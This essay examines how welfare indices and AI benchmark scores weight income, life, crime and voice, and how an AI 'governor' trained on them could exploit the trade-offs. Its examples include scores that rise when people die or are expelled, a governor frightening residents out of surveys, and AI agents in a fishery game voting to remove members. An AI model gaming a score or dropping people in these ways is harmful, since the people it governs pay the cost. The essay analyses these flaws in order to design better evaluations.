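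The 2010 *Human Development Report* put Zimbabwe's income at about $176 and its life expectancy at 47. The logarithm of 176/163 is about 0.077, and 176 × 0.077 ÷ 27 is about $0.50, which matches Ravallion's figure apart from rounding. The price is tiny because $176 is so close to $163, which made Zimbabwe's income score almost zero. The index therefore gave a small gain in income far more weight than gains in anything else.

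With an arithmetic mean and the same goalposts, a year of life would be worth about 10 per cent of income in every country, or $18 in Zimbabwe. The income floor matters as well as the formula. The 2010 report set the floor at $163, the lowest income on record, which was Zimbabwe's own in 2008. The programme later lowered it to $100. With that floor, the 2010 formula and the same data for Zimbabwe, a year of life there would have been worth about $3.70, which is still very little but seven times as much as with the $163 floor.

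Francisco Rodríguez, Klugman's head of research, defended the index in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010). He argued that the HDI measures capabilities and isn't a social welfare function, so it is a mistake to read its trade-offs as the value of anything. On this view, the huge gap between countries shows only that extra income adds very little to what people in rich countries can do. In a longer version of the article, he gave the example of a country that has just been through an HIV epidemic, which should surely give health more priority than before. An arithmetic mean can't reflect that change. He also complained that the critics had offered no ethical argument for a different formula.

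In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion (2010) replied to Rodríguez that since the arithmetic mean was dropped for its bad trade-offs, the trade-offs of its replacement must matter too. He added that the low prices were not just a result of how the index treats income, because the weight on life expectancy itself had fallen in poor countries. This holds for Zimbabwe, where an extra year of life expectancy would have added about 0.0053 to the index under the arithmetic mean but adds about 0.0017 under the geometric mean.

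The economist Sudhir Anand sides with Ravallion and defends the old formula because it gives an extra year of life the same weight in every country. Under the new formula, an extra year counts for more where people are richer and better educated. Fleurbaey (2018) answers in *On Human Development Indicators* that balanced development is valuable for societies as well as individuals, and that an index can reward it without giving less priority to lives in poor countries.

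Rodríguez is right that nobody at the United Nations meant to price a Zimbabwean year of life at 51 cents, but that defence works only while people read the index and make up their own minds. If developers trained an AI governor to raise the index, it would respond to the trade-offs whatever the designers had intended, and would give up a year of life in Zimbabwe for 52 cents. Every designer of a score should therefore run Ravallion's test, which is to work out what each indicator is worth in terms of the others, in the worst-off places as well as the typical ones, and see whether anyone would defend the answer.

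Two formulas can rank countries almost identically and still reward very different policies, so comparing rankings wouldn't have revealed the problem. Rodríguez calculated that sub-Saharan Africa's average HDI was 62.3 per cent of the world average under the new formula and would have been 64.1 per cent under the old one.

Ravallion preferred an index by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which raises each scaled value to a power between 0 and 1 and then takes an ordinary average. It ranks countries exactly as a generalized mean with $p$ between 0 and 1 would, so it limits compensation without falling to zero when one indicator does. He also dropped the logarithm for income, which Rodríguez thought he had not justified. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but produce less sensible rankings. An evaluator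 who is only choosing between finished systems might therefore prefer the HDI, but a developer who will train a system on the score should care more about the trade-offs.

The new index put strange values on both life expectancy and schooling. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, found that it valued an extra year of schooling at many times what that year adds to people's earnings.

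### Re-scoring the five towns

The five towns in Emergence World show how much the choice of average can matter. Akkil and colleagues never combined their eleven indicators into one number, but three of them are enough for an example:

- order, which is 1 minus the number of crimes divided by 683, the total in the most criminal town
- survival, which is the share of residents still alive at the end
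- voice, which is the number of public posts divided by 360, the highest total

The number of posts is a crude measure of how much say residents have. The Mixed town's 360 posts include a letter from two residents welcoming a newcomer who never arrived and a statistical study by one of them of 2,110 logged actions, and each counts as one post. The count also doesn't measure whether anyone read a post or whether writing it changed a decision.

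The crime totals come from Emergence AI, including its count of 352 for the Mixed town. All three indicators have equal weight.

| Town | Order | Survival | Voice | Arithmetic | $p = 0.5$ | Geometric | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.69 | 0.897 | 0.891 | 0.884 | 0.692 |
| Mixed | 0.48 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.595 | 0.559 | 0.526 | 0.300 |
| Gemini | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.594 | 0.394 | 0 | 0 |
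| GPT-5-mini | 1.00 | 0.0 | 0.03 | 0.343 | 0.155 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok | 0.73 | 0.0 | 0.05 | 0.261 | 0.129 | 0 | 0 |

The Claude town comes first whichever average we use. Below it, the Gemini and Mixed towns tie under the arithmetic mean, although everyone in the Gemini town survived and seven of the ten residents of the Mixed town died. The Mixed town's lower crime and 79 additional posts offset those deaths in the score. One death lowers this score as much as 36 fewer posts or 68 more crimes.

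With an arithmetic mean, the GPT-5-mini town still gets a third of the marks, nearly all of them for order, even though everybody there died within a week. Adding two indicators to the crime count reduces the problem of scoring order alone, but averaging the three this way partly restores it.

The geometric mean gives both dead towns zero, which is surely right. Unfortunately, it also gives zero to the Gemini town, which had ten living residents who wrote 281 posts. The Gemini town scores zero because its own crime total became the bottom goalpost, much as Zimbabwe's income had become the floor for income. The zero therefore doesn't measure whether people could live with that much crime.

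Raising the goalpost from 683 crimes to 1,000 increases the Gemini town's geometric mean from 0 to 0.63 and the Mixed town's from 0.53 to 0.58. The two towns switch order at a goalpost of about 890. There is no natural maximum for the number of crimes ten agents can commit in 15 days, so there is little reason to choose either 683 or 1,000, and an evaluator who preferred one town could pick a plausible goalpost that puts it ahead.

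Moving the top of a scale is safer than moving the bottom. Suppose full marks for voice required 720 posts rather than 360. Every town's voice score would halve, and under a geometric mean every total would shrink by the same proportion, so the ranking would not change. Klugman and Kovacevic give this as a distinct advantage of the geometric mean. Under an arithmetic mean, the same change would put the Gemini town, at 0.46, ahead of the Mixed town, at 0.43, where before they were tied.

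So a designer who uses a geometric mean doesn't need to set the top goalposts very precisely but has to be able to defend every zero. That is possible for survival and nutrition, where zero means that everyone is dead or has nothing to eat, but much harder for crime. One option is to set the zero at a level no plausible town would reach. Another is to use $p = 0.5$, which still gives extra weight to low scores but doesn't make the total zero because one score is. The drawback is that both dead towns in the table then score a few points instead of zero.

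Ravallion's test reveals another problem. In the Claude town, where everyone is alive, a first death would lower the survival score by a tenth. Under the geometric mean, 28 more posts would offset that death, compared with 36 under the arithmetic mean. In the Mixed town, offsetting a drop from three survivors to two would take 180 more posts under the geometric mean. The geometric mean gives more weight to each unit of something when there is less of it, so a death counts for much more when few residents are left than when everyone is alive. Weighting by scarcity makes sense for bread or bus routes, but few people would accept it for lives, and no choice of $p$ between 0 and 1 solves the problem. Survival probably shouldn't be exchangeable for posts at any exchange rate.

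### Multiplied scores in AI research

AI researchers have mostly combined indicators by multiplying them. For ranking purposes this is the same as taking a geometric mean.

An early and influential example was the AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce published in 2020. In its small simulated economy, agents gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses, while a planner learned to set income taxes. The planner's reward was equality times productivity:

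$$\left(1 - \frac{N}{N-1}\,G\right) \times \sum_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the income of agent $i$, $G$ is the Gini coefficient and $N$ is the number of agents. The fraction $N/(N-1)$ makes equality exactly 0 when one agent has everything. The trained planner scored 16 per cent higher than a well-known tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez.

We can try this score on the four bread towns from the start of the report, using loaves as income. Town B, where everyone has two loaves, comes first with 8. Town A, with 1, 2, 3 and 4 loaves, gets 6.7, and Town D, where everyone has one, gets 4. Town C, where one person has all ten loaves, gets 0. This ranking is better than the ones produced by the total or the Gini coefficient. But if the hungriest person in Town A dies, equality rises from 0.67 to 0.78, the total falls only from 10 to 9, and the score rises from 6.7 to 7. Multiplying two measures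 doesn't protect a poor person if each measure improves or barely falls when that person disappears.

The Flourishing AI Benchmark, by Hilliard and colleagues (2025), takes a geometric mean over seven dimensions that include health, relationships, meaning and faith. It scores chatbots' answers to 1,229 questions, so it measures whether a model's advice supports flourishing, not how well any population is doing. Of the 28 models they first tested, the best scored 72 out of 100. Hilliard and colleagues chose the geometric mean to encourage balance across the dimensions, but with seven dimensions it penalizes imbalance only slightly. A model that scored 80 in six dimensions and 35 in the seventh would get 71, compared with 74 under an arithmetic mean.

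*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the Chinese technology company Tencent, comes closer to scoring a governor. One language model, the allocator, hands out work to 12 smaller language models of very different ability. The work consists of mathematics problems and questions that require putting several facts together. Shi and colleagues treat each task as a job opportunity, so a recipient that gets more tasks counts as better off, even if it fails them all. They built 63 sequences of 50 tasks, each made up of tasks that suited the same recipients, so the allocator has to choose between giving most of the work to a few strong recipients and spreading it around.

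The score is

$$(1 - \text{Gini}) \times \text{return on investment}$$

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the allocator shares out tasks. Return on investment is the number of tasks completed divided by their cost, which depends on how much text the recipients produce. Shi and colleagues multiplied fairness by efficiency so that an allocator that was deeply unequal or grossly inefficient would be "heavily penalized", even if it did well on the other measure. They tested 20 models, all from 2025 or earlier, and four simple rules.

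| Allocator | Fairness (1 − Gini) | Return on investment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: the most efficient recipients | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| Best model (DeepSeek-V3-0324) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Rule: choose at random | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Lowest-scoring model (GPT-5-High) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Rule: one of the six most efficient | 0.534 | 34.25 | 17.01 |

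The penalty didn't work. The rule based only on efficiency has by far the worst fairness in the table, yet it still beats every model. Its fairness is less than half that of DeepSeek-V3-0324, but its return on investment is more than twice as high, and these differences nearly cancel when the two scores are multiplied. The compromise rule, which Shi and colleagues included to balance efficiency and wide participation, came last. That result is weaker evidence against the formula, because the compromise rule turned out to be hardly more efficient than choosing at random.

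Random choice outscored 15 of the 20 models. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models favour efficiency even when it leads to severe inequality, and the low fairness figures support this. They also found that several of the weaker allocators relied too much on recipients' initial ratings and too little on their actual performance. But random choice outscored most models without using any information about the recipients, so the score itself should be checked before anyone draws conclusions about the models' judgement.

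The most likely cause is the missing goalpost. Fairness can't go above 1, but return on investment has no upper limit, so enough efficiency can always make up for inequality. Suppose returns above 70, slightly more than any model averaged, earned no extra credit. Based only on the published averages, I estimate that the efficiency rule would then score about 0.25 × 70 = 17.5, below all 20 models. The right cap is debatable, but having no cap is also a choice, and it favours whichever allocator gets the highest return.

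The published scores aren't exactly the product of the published fairness and efficiency figures, probably because Shi and colleagues multiplied the two within each sequence of tasks and then averaged the results. Averaging first would move Claude Sonnet 4 from fifth place to first, with a score of 33.8, and DeepSeek-V3-0324 down to second. Multiplying first is better for scoring a governor, because fairness in one month shouldn't make up for inefficiency in another, but anyone who publishes a multiplied score should say which order they used.

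Shi and colleagues also tried to influence the allocators by changing their instructions. When they offered Tencent's own model, Hunyuan-TurboS, a reward for sharing work more equally, its fairness rose by 0.17 and its return on investment fell by 21 points, almost a third. Its combined score fell by only 0.42, so an evaluator who looked only at that number would have seen almost no change, even though the recipients were living under a very different policy.

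## How to count the worst off, the excluded and the dead

A score that starts by averaging each indicator over the whole population can't show whether one person lacks everything or many people each lack a little. Suppose two towns have four residents each, and an evaluator records whether each resident has enough food, safety, health care and a say in decisions. In the first town, one resident lacks all four and the others lack nothing. In the second, each resident lacks a different one. Both towns average 75 percent on every indicator, so any score calculated from those averages will be the same for both.

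| Resident | Lacks in Town K | Lacks in Town L |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Food | Food, safety, health care, a say |
| Ben | Safety | Nothing |
| Carla | Health care | Nothing |
| Dan | A say | Nothing |

In both towns, three out of four residents have enough food, three out of four are safe, three out of four have health care and three out of four have a say. Every indicator is 0.75, and so is their average, arithmetic or geometric. These figures don't show that Ana, in Town L, has none of the four. Publishing the indicators side by side wouldn't show it either. *Overview of Methods* (Alkire, Foster and colleagues) explains that dashboards and composite indices draw on totals from different sources, which don't record which deprivations fall on the same people.

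### The Alkire–Foster method

The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster designed a method for assessing each person before assessing the population. It uses two kinds of cutoff, one for each indicator and another for the number of things a person lacks (Alkire and Foster 2016, *Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*). With equal weights, the steps are as follows.

1. Set a deprivation cutoff for each indicator, such as two loaves of bread a week. A person below it is deprived in that indicator.
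2. Count each person's deprivations. Call the count $c_i$ for person $i$.
3. Choose a poverty cutoff, $k$. Anyone with at least $k$ deprivations counts as poor.
4. Work out the headcount, $H$, which is the share of people who are poor.
5. Work out the intensity, $A$, which is the average share of the indicators that poor people lack.
6. Multiply the two.

With $n$ people and $d$ indicators, the result is

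$$M_0 = H \times A = \frac{1}{nd}\sum_{i \text{ poor}} c_i$$

| Town | Poverty cutoff $k$ | $H$ | $A$ | $M_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| L | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| K | 2 | 0 | – | 0 |
| L | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

At $k = 1$ the towns still tie, because $M_0$ is then the share of all possible deprivations that occur in the town, regardless of who has them. But $H$ and $A$ differ between the towns, which is a good reason to publish all three numbers. At $k = 2$, Town K has no poverty and Town L has the same amount as at $k = 1$.

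The headcount alone would not show that a poor person had become poorer. In a worked example from MPPN, a network of governments that use such measures, two people out of four are poor. One lacks four of six things and the other lacks all six, so $M_0$ is 2/4 × 5/6 = 5/12. If the first person lost a fifth thing, the headcount would stay at one half, but $M_0$ would rise to 11/24.

The method requires data on every measure for the same person, which is hard to collect in human societies and easy in simulations. In Emergence World, for example, an evaluator could have counted each day how many residents were below 20 on at least two of their four needs.

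### How the United Nations and Bhutan use it

The best-known application is the global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes with the Oxford research centre that Alkire leads. The MPI has ten indicators with unequal weights.

| Dimension | Indicators | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Nutrition, child deaths | 1/6 |
| Education | Years of schooling, school attendance | 1/6 |
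| Standard of living | Cooking fuel, sanitation, drinking water, electricity, housing, assets | 1/18 |

Everyone in a household counts as poor if the weights of the things the household lacks add up to at least one third. UNDP's *MPI 2025 FAQs* (2025) also classes a household as "vulnerable" if its score is between one fifth and one third, and as in severe poverty if its score is one half or more. An undernourished child adds one sixth to a household's score. If the household also has no electricity, no decent toilet and only a wood fire to cook on, its score reaches one third and it counts as poor.

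According to UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026), 1.2 billion (18.9 per cent) of the 6.3 billion people in 108 developing countries are poor in this sense. More than half of them are children. UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) reports an increase of 51.5 million people since the previous update, on a like-for-like basis.

Bhutan's Gross National Happiness index turns the method round and counts what people have. It covers 33 indicators in nine domains, including health, time use, good governance and community life, and sets a level of sufficiency for each. People with sufficiency in at least 66 per cent of the weighted indicators count as happy. Centre for Bhutan & GNH Studies' *GNH Indicators for GNH Index & GNH of Business Assessment* shows the calculation for 2022, when 48.08 per cent of people were happy and the rest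 had sufficiency in 57.89 per cent of the indicators on average:

$$0.4808 + (0.5192 \times 0.5789) = 0.781$$

This is the same as 1 minus $M_0$, where everyone below the 66 per cent line counts as poor. The index was 0.743 in 2010 and 0.756 in 2015. Over the same twelve years, the share of people in the lowest group, with sufficiency in less than half of the indicators, fell from 10.4 to 6.4 per cent. The people in that group at the end were hardly better off than those in it at the start, with about 45 per cent sufficiency in both years.

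### What the cutoffs hide

Gallegos (2017) points out that poverty rankings from counting measures typically depend on choices of method. For example, suppose all four residents of a third town lack two things each. At $k = 2$ the town's $M_0$ is 0.5, twice Town L's. At $k = 3$ its $M_0$ is 0, while Town L's is still 0.25. An evaluator should therefore calculate $M_0$ at several values of $k$ and be suspicious of any ranking that depends on which value is used.

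The poverty cutoff also ignores the deprivations of anyone who has too few to count as poor. At $k = 2$, Town K has a perfect record although Ana has no food. The Centre for Bhutan and GNH Studies' *Launch of the 2022 GNH Index Results* (2023) describes Karma Lhadon, a 70-year-old widow and farmer who can't read, has a low income and often loses crops to monkeys and wild boar. She is also healthy, devout and close to her neighbours, and has sufficiency in 71 per cent of the indicators. She therefore counts as happy, and her low income doesn't lower the index. That may well respect her own view of her life, but a government could let her income fall further without lowering its score.

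A cutoff creates odd incentives too. Suppose an MPI household's deprivations add up to exactly one third, the cutoff for counting as poor. Connecting it to the electricity grid removes 1/18, so the household stops being poor and its whole third drops out of the index. Connecting a household deprived in all ten indicators removes only 1/18. Per person, the first connection lowers the index six times as much as the second. This matters little when statisticians use the MPI to describe countries, but a governor trained to lower $M_0$ would learn to look for households at or just above the cutoff and leave the most deprived until last.

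The deprivation cutoffs are better justified, because many indicators only rank conditions. A private toilet is better than a shared latrine, but nobody can say by how much, and a yes-or-no cutoff avoids inventing a number. However, it also treats a resident with no bread and a resident with 1.9 loaves as equally deprived. Where the size of the shortfall is meaningful, as it is for bread, Alkire and Foster offer versions of the measure that take it into account.

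### Adding up people's lives

An evaluator can avoid using a poverty cutoff by giving each person a single level of well-being and then combining those levels. The rule for combining them determines how much the worst off count.

Suppose a governor can either raise 1,000 people from 7 to 7.1 on a ten-point scale or raise 50 people from 2 to 4. Both policies add 100 points, so they tie if the evaluator simply sums (as the WELLBY does). If the evaluator takes the square root of each person's level before summing, the gains become

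$$1000\,(\sqrt{7.1} - \sqrt{7}) \approx 18.8 \qquad 50\,(\sqrt{4} - \sqrt{2}) \approx 29.3$$

and the second policy wins. Taking square roots shrinks gains at the top of the scale more than gains at the bottom. Logarithms do so more strongly.

| Rule | Gain to the 1,000 | Gain to the 50 | People rising from 7 to 7.1 needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Sum of square roots | 18.8 | 29.3 | about 1,560 |
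| Sum of logarithms | 14.2 | 34.7 | about 2,440 |
| Worst off first | – | – | No number is enough |

Philosophers call the two middle rules prioritarian, after Derek Parfit's lecture "Equality or Priority?", published in 1995. Parfit distinguished caring about the gap between people from giving a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. A governor scored on the Gini coefficient can improve its score by burning the richest resident's bread, whereas under a prioritarian rule, making anyone worse off lowers the score.

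A prioritarian rule also gives different scores to the two towns described at the start of this section. Everyone in Town K has three things out of four, so the square roots of the residents' scores add up to 4 × √0.75 = 3.46. In Town L they add up to 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3. The evaluator has to combine each person's indicators before taking square roots, because taking the square root of each indicator's average would give both towns the same score again.

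The rule needs well-being levels that are comparable between people, which are hard to get from survey answers. It also has an odd effect when a choice affects only one person. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve argued in 2009 that someone choosing between a safe treatment and a risky one may reasonably pick whichever has the better expected result for her. A prioritarian governor gives extra weight to the outcome in which she does badly, so it would sometimes steer her towards the safe treatment against her own sensible preference. This is a real drawback for a governor that makes many decisions on behalf of individuals, but a modest one if the rule is as mild as a square root.

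The last rule in the table compares the worst-off person under each policy, then the second worst-off if those tie, and so on. It comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which allows inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. Rawls meant this principle for a society's basic institutions and for groups of people. When the rule is applied to individuals and to every decision, it faces an objection that the economist Kenneth Arrow raised in 1973. Some medical treatments barely keep a person alive and cost so much that paying for them would impoverish everyone else. If the patient is the worst-off person in town, the rule requires the governor to pay. A single measurement error could also change the whole score, as it could when taking the minimum of several indicators.

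A mild prioritarian rule is the most defensible of these for the general part of a score. But it doesn't guarantee anyone anything, since enough small gains to comfortable people can still outweigh one resident's starvation.

### Floors

A floor is a minimum that a governor must meet regardless of the rest of its score. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known defence of this idea in "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987), arguing that what matters morally is that everyone has enough.

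Evaluators often check a floor by counting the people below it, which can be worse than having no floor. Suppose everyone needs two loaves, three residents have 1.5, 1.5 and 0, and the governor has one loaf to give away. The governor scores best by splitting the loaf between the two residents who have 1.5, because that cuts the count from three to one, whereas giving it to the resident with none leaves the count at three.

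| Measure | Before | Half a loaf to each of the first two | Whole loaf to the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| People below two loaves | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Total shortfall (loaves) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of squared shortfalls | 4.5 | 4 | 1.5 |

Feeding the starving resident, who has no bread, doesn't change the headcount, and both choices reduce the total shortfall equally. Feeding that resident ranks higher only when each person's shortfall is squared. Economists have used this family of measures for income poverty since James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke proposed it in 1984. Alkire and Foster adapted it to cover several indicators.

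Critics of floors object that a tiny shortfall can override an enormous gain. In a town of 1,000, suppose one policy gives all but one resident an excellent life, and that resident gets 1.99 loaves instead of two. Another policy gives everybody two loaves and a dreary life. A governor scored on a strict two-loaf floor would choose the second policy. In practice, measurement error would also make somebody appear slightly below the floor almost every month, and a governor might tamper with the figure, as Chinese officials did with their veto targets.

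The objection holds against a strict floor set at a comfortable level. Squaring the shortfall deals with most of it, because a gap of 0.01 loaves adds 0.0001 to the total and a gap of two loaves adds 4. But a governor can offset any finite penalty with large enough gains elsewhere. The best arrangement is probably two lines. The lower one, set at a harm such as starvation or death from violence, should be absolute, since no breach of it is trivial. Between that line and an adequate standard of living, the penalty should grow with the square of the shortfall.

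Even a low floor can be impossible to meet. If there isn't enough food for everyone, every policy fails a pass-or-fail floor, including the one that saves the most people. The evaluator then has to compare how badly each policy fails, and the next experiment shows how much the result depends on whom the evaluator counts.

### Improving the figures by losing people

In Town L, $M_0$ is 0.25 because Ana lacks all four things. If she dies and the evaluator recalculates over the three remaining residents, $M_0$ falls to zero. The Alkire–Foster method identifies exactly who is worst off, but the governor's score still improves when she dies. Averages, minimums and headcounts share this weakness when the denominator, the number of people a score divides by, can shrink, as in the Town A example.

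*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents faced this choice. In the game, GovSim-SelfGovern, five agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds. Each needs seven units of fish per round, and an agent that falls short and has no savings drops out for good. After fishing, the agents discuss what to do, write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. A law can limit catches, move savings around or remove a member.

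In the harshest version, the lake shrinks until it can yield 28 units a round, enough for four agents. Rehm ran each arrangement 40 times, five times with each of eight models. His main measure, "intact-community survival", requires the community to last all 12 rounds without anyone starving. Members whom the others voted out don't count as starved, so a community can expel members and still count as intact. Rehm acknowledges this and tracks removals separately.

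| Arrangement | "Intact" runs | Average members left at the end (of 5) | Share of original members left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No laws | 0% | 0.45 | 9% |
| Majority vote | 2.5% | 0.45 | 9% |
| One agent decides | 15% | 0.47 | 9% |
| Majority vote, extended reasoning | 27.5% | 0.82 | 16% |
| Majority vote, treasury of 100 units | 27.5% | 1.40 | 28% |

Extended reasoning, which lets a model think at length before it proposes or votes, and a stocked treasury each produced 11 intact runs out of 40. In all 11 intact runs with extended reasoning, the group removed members, while in ten of the 11 with the treasury it kept all five members. Among runs in which anyone reached the end, an average of about 2.2 members remained with extended reasoning and about 4.3 with the treasury.

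Letting one agent decide raised the intact rate from 2.5 to 15 per cent but left the average number of survivors almost unchanged. Under ordinary majority voting, the only run scored as intact was one in which a law removed four of the five members, including its author, and left a community of one.

The experiment shows that groups can survive in two very different ways and get the same headline number. It doesn't show that extended reasoning makes agents ruthless or that treasuries make them kind. The treasury groups had an easier problem, with 100 more units to live on, and all of their successes came from three of the eight models.

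Rehm's measure has some merit. When a lake can't feed everyone, an early and orderly removal may save the rest, and a measure that scored it the same as mass starvation would be misleading. Counting the remaining members against the original five handles this better, because it still allows removal but lowers the score for each member removed. A group that removes one member and keeps four scores 80 per cent, a group that removes four scores 20 per cent, and a group that starves scores zero.

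Agents were also more willing to remove someone when the ballot didn't show who would go. Rehm took one removal law and varied what voters saw, collecting 2,382 usable votes. Only 8 per cent voted for the law when the preview named the victim, compared with 55 per cent when the removal would happen in a later round and the preview showed nobody leaving. Most voters in the deferred version mentioned the removal in their explanations, so they had understood the law. A score that leaves out removed people makes their loss similarly easy to overlook.

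**Survivors' inequality.** Akkil and colleagues counted Emergence World's survivors against the ten agents who started, as they should have, but their Gini coefficient ignores the dead. That is how the Mixed town scored 0.59, not far above the Claude and Gemini towns, with only three residents left. If $n$ of $N$ original residents survive and the dead hold nothing, the coefficient for the original population is

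$$G_{\text{all}} = 1 - \frac{n}{N}\left(1 - G_{\text{survivors}}\right)$$

For the Mixed town this gives 1 − 0.3 × 0.41 = 0.88. The Claude and Gemini figures don't change because nobody died in those towns. The published Gini coefficient of 0.59 is also a problem because the maximum among three people is 2/3, so 0.59 is close to the worst possible result. Akkil and colleagues treat anything above 0.60 as substantial concentration, a level that three survivors could barely reach.

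**People outside the survey.** Surveys can also leave out living people. In the early 1990s, Bhutan drove out roughly 100,000 of its Nepali-speaking residents, perhaps a sixth of its population, and most of them spent the next fifteen years or more in refugee camps in Nepal. The government maintained that many had left willingly or had never been citizens. Bhutan began its happiness surveys later, so it did not expel them to improve the index. But the surveys interview only people who live in Bhutan, so the index has never covered the people the country treated worst.

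Gaps in data can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Many of the surveys behind the MPI don't ask about child deaths in households without a woman of reproductive age, and some don't measure adults' nutrition. UNDP assumes that a household with nobody eligible to be measured on an indicator isn't deprived in it, but calls this a strong assumption and is looking for a better one. The MPI does better with children who have died, since a child's death counts as a deprivation for the household for five years.

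### Deciding in advance whom to count

The remedy is to list everyone under the governor's authority before it takes over, and to divide by the number of people on that list until the evaluation ends. Someone other than the governor should draw up the list. It should include people missing from official registers, such as homeless residents and undocumented migrants, and, if the governor allocates something, everyone who applies for it. The evaluator also has to decide beforehand how to handle anyone who can't be measured.

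| What happens to a resident | How to count them |
|---|---|
| Dies | Keep them on the list with zero for every indicator |
| The governor jails them | Interview them in jail, without the governor present |
| The governor expels or deletes them | Count as a death, unless an independent evaluator can establish how they are living |
| Leaves freely | Follow them up or, failing that, keep their last recorded level and publish the number of leavers |
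| Can't be reached, or won't answer | Calculate the score twice, assuming the worst and then the best |

In human populations, some people die under any government, and a larger share die in a town of pensioners than in a town of students. The evaluator should therefore compare the number of deaths with the number expected for people of the same ages. This adjustment is unnecessary for simulated agents that don't age.

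The score should penalize a governor less for residents who leave freely than for those it expels. If every departure counted as a death, a governor could protect its score by stopping people from leaving. Counting free leavers at their last recorded level removes most of that incentive. A governor could still gain by making unhappy residents leave before their lives got worse, so the number of leavers has to be public.

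Calculating the score twice, first assuming that everyone who didn't answer has enough food and then that none of them do, shows how much the missing answers matter. Suppose 80 of 100 residents answer a survey and eight of them are short of food. The true figure for the town lies between 8 and 28 per cent. If a rival governor has full data and 15 per cent of its residents are short of food, we can't tell which town is better fed. Reporting only the 10 per cent rate among those who answered would make the first town look better fed, and a governor could lower that rate further by frightening hungry residents out of answering.

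Newcomers belong in a separate score. Including them in an average would reward a governor for admitting only people who are already doing well, and adding them to a total would reward population growth for its own sake. In the 2026 MPI figures, the share of people in poverty fell in Angola and Zambia while the number of poor people rose, because the population grew faster than poverty declined. Whether those countries improved depends on which figure is used. Scoring a fixed list of people measures only whether those who were there at the start are better off. An evaluator can draw up a new list each year so that children and migrants are soon included in one.

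## Setting the weights, or declining to set them

The averages used to rank the five Emergence World towns weighted order, survival and voice equally, but nobody had argued for equal weights. An evaluator could instead have given survival half the weight, asked the residents how to weight the three, or declined to combine the numbers.

### What a weight means

It's natural to read a weight as a statement of importance, so that equal weights mean equal importance. In an average, though, a weight helps to set a rate of exchange, meaning how much of one good makes up for losing some of another. Decancq and Lugo (2010), in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, work out this rate for the whole family of generalized means. Suppose two indicators have weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and scaled values $x_1$ and $x_2$, and their goalposts are $r_1$ and $r_2$ units apart. One unit of the first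 is then worth

$$\frac{w_1}{w_2} \times \frac{r_2}{r_1} \times \left(\frac{x_2}{x_1}\right)^{1-p}$$

units of the second. Under an arithmetic mean, $p$ is 1 and the last factor disappears.

In the five towns, survivors range from 0 to 10 and crimes from 0 to 683, which is why equal weights made one life worth about 68 crimes. If order gets 60 per cent of the weight and survival 20 per cent, a life is worth 23 crimes. If the weights stay equal but the crime goalpost moves to 1,000, a life is worth 100. An evaluator who says that survival and order matter equally therefore hasn't specified how many crimes equal one life until the goalposts are public too, and an official could change that number by moving a goalpost and leaving the weights alone.

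Decancq and Lugo conclude that the final test of any set of weights is whether the trade-offs it implies are reasonable. This is easiest to judge in natural units, because most people have a view on whether a life is worth 23 thefts but not on whether survival should get a weight of 0.33 or 0.4.

### Weights from designers, experts and data

Decancq and Lugo compare eight ways of choosing weights, some based on data, some on judgement and some on both. Data alone can't determine the weights, because they describe how things are, not what is worth having (David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is"). Weights can be set by judgement, but then someone has to decide whose judgement to use, and everyone who disagrees is scored by someone else's idea of a good life.

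**Equal weights** are the most common choice. They are simple, and they let a designer with no good reason to favour one indicator avoid appearing to do so. But they aren't neutral. The old Human Development Index weighted its three dimensions equally, and Decancq and Lugo put its implied value of an extra year of life at nearly $7,000 in Belgium and about $300 in Côte d'Ivoire. The effect of equal weights also depends on how the designer divides the list, since splitting health into two indicators doubles its share relative to everything else.

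**Expert weights** come from people who know the subject. In one common method, each expert divides a fixed budget of points among the dimensions. Decancq and Lugo describe a European index of active citizenship whose designers asked 27 experts and used the median answers. One worry is who picks the experts. Another is that experts usually rate importance without seeing the goalposts. A doctor who gives health 40 points out of 100 hasn't said how many school places she would give up for a hospital bed, but her answer helps set that trade-off in the index.

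Asking experts to set the weights may not change much. The economists Shyamal Chowdhury and Lyn Squire called equal weighting "obviously convenient but also universally considered to be wrong". They then surveyed development researchers around the world about the weights in the Human Development Index, and the average answer was statistically indistinguishable from equal weights.

**Statistical weights** are calculated from the data by a formula. Principal component analysis, the best-known technique, finds the weighted combination of indicators that captures the most variation in the data. Its defenders want to avoid counting the same thing twice when several indicators move together. Applied to the order, survival and voice scores of the five towns, it gives survival a weight of 0.58, voice 0.62 and order −0.53. Crime would then raise a town's score, because in this small sample the towns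 with more crime also tended to have more posts and more survivors. Five towns are far too few for a serious analysis, but a larger sample would only estimate the pattern more precisely and still wouldn't justify rewarding crime.

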